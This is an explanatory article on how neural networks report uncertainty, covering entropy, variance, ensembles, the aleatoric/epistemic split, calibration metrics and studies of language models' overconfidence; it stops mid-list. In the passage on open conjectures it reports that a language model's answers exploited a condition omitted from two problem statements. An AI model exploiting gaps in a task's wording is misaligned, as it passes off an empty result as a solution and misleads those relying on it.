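# Whether predictive uncertainty shows what a neural network does not know, and when networks are confidently wrong

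## What do a network's variance and entropy measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Many networks output more than a single answer. One that sorts images into categories assigns a probability to each category, and one that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can include a margin of error. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how to produce these figures and how far to rely on them. A post office that sorts letters by machine could pass envelopes with uncertain readings to a clerk, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) suggest in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. This helps only if those are the envelopes the machine would otherwise misread. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what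 they don't know".

Most of this work rests on two measures of spread: entropy, where the network chooses among categories, and variance, where it predicts a number.

### From raw scores to a measure of spread

Consider a network that reads handwritten digits, and give it a single image. Its last layer produces ten numbers, one for each digit. These are the logits, raw scores that may be negative or large and need not add up to anything. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

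pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The ten probabilities form the predictive distribution for that image. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

With three classes, logits of 4, 2 and 0 have exponentials of 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63, so the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the confidence is 87%. Logits of 104, 102 and 100 would give the same result, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also sum to 100% whatever the image. Rudner and Toner illustrate the consequence with a zip-code reader that is shown a page with a bug splattered across it. The reader has no output for "none of the above", so the whole 100% goes to the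 digits.

Entropy condenses the predictive distribution into one number:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The quantity −log₂ pₖ is the surprise of outcome k, measured in bits. An outcome with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability one quarter has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. It is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely, with a maximum of 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten digits. The three-class example above has an entropy of 0.64 bit. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. At 50% confidence in one digit, the entropy is 1 bit if the other half of the probability is on a single digit and 2.58 bits if it is spread evenly over the remaining nine.

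Where the answer is a number, variance does the same job. Ordinary training for regression, the prediction of numerical values, yields one output and no spread at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead use a network with two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it to minimise

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

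where y is the observed value. A large variance softens the penalty for a miss in the second term but costs something in the first. For a group of similar inputs the sum is smallest when σ² equals their average squared miss. The training data therefore need no labels for uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*: the variance falls out of the attempt to fit the values. It is, in effect, a forecast of squared error, learned from the misses on the training data.

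### Why researchers use several models

A single distribution does not distinguish between two situations that call for different responses. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give 50/50 odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no similar source would help predict the coin flip. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with the coin, is called aleatoric (from the Latin for dice), while uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge, as with the Swahili word, is called epistemic.

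Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give active learning as an example of a decision where the difference matters. In active learning, a program picks the inputs that human annotators should label. If it picks by entropy alone, the annotators will work on images too blurred for the network to learn from as well as on useful ones.

The standard way to separate the two is to consult several models that all fit the training data. If every one of them returns 50/50, the data would seem to support that answer. If they return different answers, the data have left the matter open. There are three common ways of getting such a set:

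- An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train theirs, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order, and then average the predictions.
- Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it running at prediction time, so that repeated passes through one network give different outputs, and they read the uncertainty from the spread.
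- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of fixed values. Training updates an initial distribution, the prior, into a posterior, and the prediction averages over the posterior. The exact calculation is out of reach for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution or draw samples, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the inexpensive approximations often differ substantially from the most faithful ones.

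### The two decompositions

Suppose M models give the distributions p₁ to p_M for one input, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

Total entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain the mutual information I as the amount that observing the true label would reveal about which model is right. It is zero exactly when all the models give the same distribution, because the label then reveals nothing about which one is right.

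For numerical predictions the law of total variance gives the counterpart:

Var(y) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

Four networks might forecast noon temperatures of 18, 18, 22 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the four forecasts is 4, so the total variance is 5, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees.

Depeweg and colleagues (2017) set out both splits in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, labeling the first term of each aleatoric and the second epistemic. These labels are still used. With only one model, the second term is always zero because there are no other models whose predictions could differ. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that this zero reflects an inability to express epistemic uncertainty and is not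 evidence that the model has none.

Four models and two classes are enough to see how the entropy version behaves. All figures are in bits.

| Case | Probabilities for the two classes | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four models give 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Two give 100/0, two give 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | All four give 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

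Cases A and B have the same total entropy because the average prediction in both is 50/50. Splitting the entropy distinguishes them, because each model in A predicts 50/50, while each model in B gives one outcome a probability of 100%, and half of them must be wrong.

Suppose the second class is the true one in case C. The log loss, the usual score for a probabilistic prediction, is −log₂ of the probability given to the true class, which is 6.64 bits here. The total entropy is 0.08 bit and the disagreement is zero, so this is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with low reported uncertainty.

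Smith and Gal point out that mutual information, which measures disagreement between ensemble members, can never exceed the total entropy, because expected entropy cannot be negative. When the averaged prediction is sharp, such as 99/1, mutual information must also be small, so checking it separately gives no extra protection against a confident error. An ensemble can still help if a member that disagrees pulls the average away from 99/1, which raises the total entropy.

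Mutual information can also be small when the models differ. If two models give 60/40 and two give 40/60, they choose opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.03 bit, because each model's own entropy accounts for nearly all of the total. Wimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the decomposition as a trivial result of information theory but question whether its two terms are the right measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

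### How firm is the line between the two kinds?

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a "modeling convention", and several examples show why. Hüllermeier and Waegeman plot two classes that overlap along a single measured feature. No amount of further data on that feature will separate the classes where they overlap, so the uncertainty there counts as aleatoric. With a second feature, the classes separate cleanly. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss could be predicted better than chance by someone who knew the coin's full physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) allows one exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which physical law makes irreducibly random. Very few inputs to neural networks involve such events.

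Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data", while researchers measure it by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. The proof uses a world with only two locations. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin flip. At the second, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label.

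An ideal reasoner asked about the second location has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the hidden bit would remove it, so all of it is mutual information, which the measure counts as epistemic. But a million more examples from the first location would still leave 1 bit, so if epistemic uncertainty is defined as reducible, this should not count as epistemic. One example from the second location would remove it. Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until someone specifies which data are available.

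A more common problem is that people read the terms as descriptions of the world, when they describe the models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that expected entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and can be a very poor one when there is little data. In Case A, for example, the four networks might all return 50/50 because the word "kichwa" was missing from their training data. The decomposition would then label the whole bit of uncertainty "aleatoric", although looking the word up in a dictionary would resolve it.

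### Where the truth comes in

Entropy and variance each equal the average loss of the best possible answer if the predictive distribution is correct. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive them by choosing a loss function, finding the answer with the lowest average loss under that assumption, and using that average as the measure of uncertainty. Squared error gives the variance, and log loss gives the entropy. The 0.08 bit in case C is therefore the average log loss of a 99/1 prediction when the first class really does turn up 99 times in 100, with ninety-nine losses of 0.0145 bit and one of 6.64 bits.

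If the second class actually occurs in 10 of every 100 such inputs, the average log loss rises to 0.68 bit. The entropy of the 90/10 mixture accounts for 0.47 bit, which even a perfect forecaster would incur, and the other 0.21 bit is the extra loss from predicting 99/1 instead of 90/10. The models' outputs have not changed, so their entropy is still 0.08 bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for separating the model's uncertainty (0.08), its performance (0.68) and the dispersion of the data (0.47). Only the first can be computed from the model alone, and they conclude that it is not by itself a reliable indicator of whether to trust the model.

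Every term in both decompositions is computed from the models' outputs. True labels shaped those outputs during training, but a new input has no label, and neither formula would use one. If the first class had been the true one in case C, the log loss would have been 0.01 bit instead of 6.64, but the whole row of the table would be the same. The formulas also have no term for bias, the systematic error that the models may share.

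### Four combinations of error and uncertainty

Error and reported uncertainty are separate quantities, so they can combine in four ways, all of which would occur in an ordinary day at the sorting machine. When the machine reads a cleanly printed 3 as a 3 at 99%, error and uncertainty are both low. When it reads a smudged stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, it gives 55% to the 7. If the digit is a 7, error is low but uncertainty is high, and a clerk spends a few seconds checking it. If the digit is a 1, error and uncertainty are both high, and the clerk catches the mistake. The post office wanted the uncertainty figure for this last case.

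Suppose a letter arrives from abroad, where the writer draws the digit 1 with a long upstroke. A machine trained on domestic handwriting reads it as a 7 with 99% confidence. The reading is wrong but its uncertainty is low, so nobody checks the letter and it goes to the wrong town.

Image classifiers can be confidently wrong about ordinary photographs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test images that EfficientNet mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Kendall and Gal cite a more serious case, the first death involving an assisted driving system. In May 2016, the system's perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had registered high uncertainty.

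To "know what it does not know", a machine would have to make most of its errors among its uncertain answers. Rudner and Toner describe this requirement as signalling uncertainty neither too often nor too rarely. A sorter that marks every envelope as uncertain catches all its errors but saves no labour. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also require uncertainty to rise when inputs come from a completely different source than the training data. Testing these requirements means comparing the machine's uncertainty scores with a record of which answers were right, which has to come from people who know where the letters should have gone. Researchers can then check calibration (whether answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time) and ranking ability (whether wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones).

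An envelope sorter that is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence still misreads one in a hundred of those envelopes, so one confident error is compatible with a sound estimate. An error rate clearly above 1% over many such envelopes would count against the estimate.

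## How is the match between uncertainty and error tested?

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers run the network on labelled inputs that were not in its training data, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. The calibration curve, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are three ways of comparing confidence with correctness, and the same network can do well on one and badly on another.

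### The calibration curve

No finite test can check calibration separately at every level of confidence, because few answers share exactly the same one. Testers therefore pool similar answers, as Guo and colleagues do:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, often 10 or 15, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
2. For each bin, compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that were right.
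3. Plot accuracy against average confidence.

For a calibrated network the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a thousand answers fall into three bins:

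| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0 |
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065. The network is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

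In 2017, Guo and colleagues used these tools to compare a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a newer 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) attributes a surge of interest in calibration among machine-learning researchers to this finding.

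### Weaknesses of the binned figure

The ECE depends on how many bins the tester chooses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests a probe on 842 questions. The probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* plots one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins to illustrate the effect of the number of bins, and proposes a method that derives the bins from the data.

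Bins with few answers also bias the measurement. If a bin holds ten answers at 85% confidence, the closest possible accuracy is 80% or 90%, so the measured gap is at least 5 percentage points even for a perfectly calibrated network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that this bias grows with the number of bins and also depends on the model's accuracy, which makes models harder to compare.

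Accuracy also affects the comparison more directly. If a model reports the same confidence q on every question and its accuracy a is lower, its ECE is q − a. A second model that also reports q on every question, but whose accuracy is between a and q, gets a lower ECE, although its confidence is no more informative. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across language models and tasks.

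For confident errors, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the highest-confidence bin matters more than the average gap across all bins. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), language models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence on five levels. At the highest level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A gap of 0.25 at that level would mean that answers given with about 95% confidence were right only about 70% of the time.

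### Ranking wrong answers below right ones

The post office can tolerate inaccurate percentages as long as the misread envelopes have the highest uncertainty. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the share of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, with each tie counted as half a pair.

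Suppose four right answers have confidences of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 85% and 60%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The wrong answer at 85% is less confident than two of the right ones. The wrong answer at 60% is less confident than three and ties with the fourth. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5 / 8, or 0.69. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all six would leave it at 0.69, even though the average confidence would drop from 78% to 39%.

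If a network gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 900 are right, the answers share one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Someone with time to check 100 answers couldn't use confidence to choose which ones, and would find about 10 of the 100 errors by picking at random. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE and no power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

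A network can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If the 900 right answers all had a confidence of 65% and the 100 wrong ones all had 45%, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the ECE would be 0.36.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder form of the first case in practice. They compared the confidence that language models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Of the 842 answers, 28% were right. Stated confidence, once calibrated, had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%. Agreement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its resolution, the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, was twice as high (0.064 against 0.032).

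ECE and AUROC can rank two confidence measures in opposite orders, even on identical answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, for five open language models on four sets of questions. When computed after the question alone, this probability had the better average ECE (0.309 against 0.433), but stated confidence had the better AUROC (0.702 against 0.568).

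### Withholding the most uncertain answers

The risk-coverage curve measures what the post office gains by sending uncertain envelopes to a clerk. Choose a confidence threshold and withhold every answer below it, which researchers call abstention. If C right and E wrong answers remain out of N, then, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026),

coverage = (C + E) / N  and  selective risk = E / (C + E).

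Repeating this for every threshold and plotting risk against coverage gives the curve. If correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, the risk falls as coverage shrinks. The thousand answers at 90% all have the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them, and withholding half at random leaves the risk at 10%.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) applied the test to language models that screen online content. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 13.6% of the remaining items when a random half was withheld, and on 4.4% when the half it was least confident about was withheld. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate fell from 46.4% to 33.2%. This was a larger drop in percentage points, but about a third of the answers in the model's more confident half were still wrong.

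AUROC would not distinguish those two end points, because it ignores the number of errors. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give this as a reason not to rely on AUROC alone. They also criticise the usual alternative, the area under the risk-coverage curve, for giving too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Such an error raises the risk at almost every coverage level, and raises it most at low coverage, where few other answers are accepted. Their replacement divides the number of accepted errors by all N inputs instead of only the accepted ones. This changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets they tried.

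Tied confidence scores also cause problems here. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an existing program that ranked answers even when their confidence was equal. This adds noise to the curve, especially when many scores are exactly 0 or 1.

### Two rates that people confuse

Suppose a network gives 900 right answers, 855 of them above the confidence threshold, and 100 wrong answers, 20 of them above it. "The rate of confident errors" could then mean any of these:

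| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are confident | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 20 / 875 | 2.3% |
| Share of all answers that are confident errors | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |

The filter lets through 20% of the network's errors. The selective risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 2.3%, and this is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to act on an accepted answer. Traub and colleagues prefer to compare methods by the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which is 2% here.

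When the questions get harder, one of the first two figures can change while the other stays the same. Suppose only 500 of the thousand answers are right and the threshold still passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The share of errors that are confident stays at 20%, but the share of confident answers that are wrong rises from 2.3% to 17%, because 475 right and 100 wrong answers now pass.

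Published figures use all three denominators:

- Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, divide by errors, and count those made with a confidence of at least 90%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) does the same for frontier models that answer questions by searching for evidence. Under a provisional regrading, about half of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100, and under the original grading the share was higher.
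- *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) divides by confident answers. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, made 13 errors among 169 answers above a threshold of 0.8 on one dataset (7.7%) and 28 among 849 on another (3.3%). A second model, Laya, made 65 errors among 127 on the first dataset (51%).
- *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) divides by all cases, and reports confident errors in 6.7% of them for ChatGPT and 31.7% for Meta AI.

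A reader who compared the "half" in the first item with the 6.7% in the last would be comparing different quantities.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident in a subgroup

The ECE can be zero even when a network is overconfident on some kinds of input. In the earlier example, 900 of the thousand answers given at 90% confidence were right. Suppose 900 of the inputs are common cases, with 870 right answers, and 100 are rare cases, with 30. At the post office, the rare cases might be letters from abroad. At 90% confidence, we would expect 810 right answers among the common cases and 90 among the rare ones, so there are 60 more than expected in the first group and 60 fewer in the second. These differences cancel, so the ECE is zero. But the rare cases contain 70 of the 100 errors, and only 30% of the answers to them are right.

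If the tester knows which inputs belong to the rare group, a separate calibration curve for that group reveals the miscalibration. But often nobody has defined the groups. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for them automatically. For each answer, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then train a network to place inputs with similar differences close together, and average the differences within each neighbourhood. A negative average means the model is overconfident on those inputs.

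The first test used artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one accurate, whose combined calibration curve looked nearly perfect. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local errors. Tests on four benchmarks and twelve language models revealed such hidden regions in many cases, though some models were off by a similar amount everywhere. A single right or wrong answer is little evidence about a probability, so the estimates are unreliable in regions with few labelled examples, such as those made up of rare groups.

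A correction based only on confidence scores cannot solve the problem, because it would treat a common case and a rare case the same way if both scored 90%. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the remaining discrepancy grouping loss and finds that it persists in vision and language networks after recalibration. In ConvNeXt, an image classifier, grouping loss was larger than the ordinary calibration error. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also finds substantial grouping loss in language models.

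Additional information about an answer can help show whether its confidence score is too high or too low. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examined answers with an initial confidence of 90–100% and the written reasoning that led to them. In all six subject areas shown in the paper, the scores were still too high after a standard recalibration when the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and too low when it did not.

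### A hundred open conjectures

A study of research mathematics found very poor calibration but some sign of ranking ability, the opposite of the thousand identical scores. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to curved spaces. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known, and the model had to rate its chance of resolving each one at 50% or more.

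On August 12, 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success. Instances of the same model family then worked on all 100 conjectures until September 1, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel reviewers. A solution counted only after a separate instance had checked it. The researchers also had the proofs formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

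Thirteen conjectures were excluded. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, two by the model itself while it drew up the list and six in published work. In two more, the written problem omitted a condition, and the model's answer exploited the omission. The other three had no clear true-or-false form. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
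|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but there were only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and giving 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher included four of the nine successes. Those 17 had a success rate of 24%, against 7% for the rest, but a mathematician who pursued only them would still have failed on 13.

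The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from how the problems were selected. The model chose them, and a search for conjectures it rates above 50% will tend to collect those it overrates. The design also doesn't test its ratings below 50%. The ratings were forecasts of success, which is different from confidence in an answer. Of the 78 conjectures the model did not solve, it made only partial progress on 75 and claimed no solution to them, while other mathematicians settled the remaining three. The failures were therefore mostly bad forecasts rather than false proofs.

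The evidence for ranking ability is weaker. It rests on nine successes, some of which are related, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the data with related problems kept together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also did not establish that the model put equal effort into each problem. Greater effort on the problems it had rated highly could alone have produced some of the ranking.

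### Hard questions and easy ones

Two broader studies from 2026 tested calibration on questions with known answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

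Higher accuracy did not always come with better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and an ECE of 0.086. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, at 76.0%, but had a lower ECE, 0.069. Their Brier scores were equal to three decimals (0.103) because Claude's better calibration made up for its extra errors. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had the lowest ECE, 0.053, and got 70.5% right. At the other end of the range, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. It was right 55% of the time, but gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

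Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, after publishing their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence was concentrated in hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, on which accuracy averaged 59%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

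The LifeEval test is designed to vary only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American mortality tables supply the correct probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

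This effect can occur without a general bias towards overconfidence. A model that stated 75% confidence on every question would be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, and the same happens to a lesser degree whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this extreme on LifeEval, where its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one. Models trained to reason at length before answering adjusted their confidence much better, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. A single figure such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the test includes.

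### Stated confidence is not entropy

The conjecture study, ConfidenceBench and the study by Michael and colleagues all measured stated confidence, a number the model writes in its reply. Entropy is calculated from the predictive distribution, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

Models tend to favor certain numbers when they state their confidence. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five. In a small exploratory test reported in *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash got eight of twelve factual questions right but stated a confidence of 95 or 100 out of 100 on all twelve. A rule that sent answers with stated confidence below 80 to a human would have caught none of the errors.

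A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked small language models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The results correlated only weakly, with a highest correlation of 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more in the first format.

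Probabilities read directly from the model also vary with the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the text in front of it, from the bare question to the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average probability of the answer rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above that of stated confidence. Michael and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to compare answer probability with stated confidence. Once a model's written reasoning has ended with "therefore the answer should be: C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its probability no longer shows how doubtful the reasoning was.

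## Does a sharper prediction deserve more trust?

A forecast of 18 to 20 degrees for noon tomorrow is sharper than a forecast of 10 to 28 degrees, and a prediction that gives one digit 99% probability is sharper than one that gives it 60%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions. Sharpness is therefore a property of the forecasts alone and can be measured before the outcome arrives, for example from the entropy or the width of an interval, while calibration can only be checked against outcomes. The paper's principle is to look for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

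### Calibrated but useless, sharp but wrong

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather forecasting, μ would stand for everything observable about today's atmosphere, and the outcome would be tomorrow's temperature.

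The ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts the exact distribution that the computer draws from. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. This is like forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Both forecasters are calibrated in the sense that about 90% of outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, but the climatological forecaster's intervals are wider and never help anyone decide what to do on a particular day.

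A third forecaster knows the size of μ but gets its sign wrong, so it predicts a distribution centred on −μ with variance 1. Its prediction intervals are the same width as the ideal forecaster's, but only 54% of outcomes would fall inside them.

The log score penalises both faults. For a numerical forecast it is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the observed value. If the forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and it misses by e, then apart from a constant the score is the same loss that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise in training,

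ln σ + e² / 2σ²

and lower is better. Suppose a temperature forecast misses by 3 degrees. With σ = 1 the score is 0 + 4.5 = 4.5, and with σ = 3 it is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. If the miss is only half a degree, the narrow forecast scores 0.13 and the wide one 1.11. The narrow forecast does better whenever the miss is below about 1.6 degrees, so a small σ pays off only for a forecaster who is usually that accurate.

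| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Outcomes inside | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 90.0% | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 90.7% | 1.75 |
| Wrong sign | 3.29 | 54% | 3.42 |

The top two rows are simulation results from Gneiting and colleagues, and the last row is calculated from the same set-up. The scores include the constant, 0.92.

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. The log score is proper, and so is the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome. If the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is lowest at q = 0.3. The absolute difference is not proper, because its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. A forecaster would therefore score best by claiming to be certain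 that the day will be dry.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Computing them starts with grouping the forecasts that state the same probability p̂ᵢ. Each group makes up a share wᵢ of all forecasts, and the event occurs with frequency pᵢ within the group and p̄ overall. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the formula to a classifier, where the event is that the chosen answer is right.

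- Uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of the outcomes. It depends on the problem and not on the forecaster.
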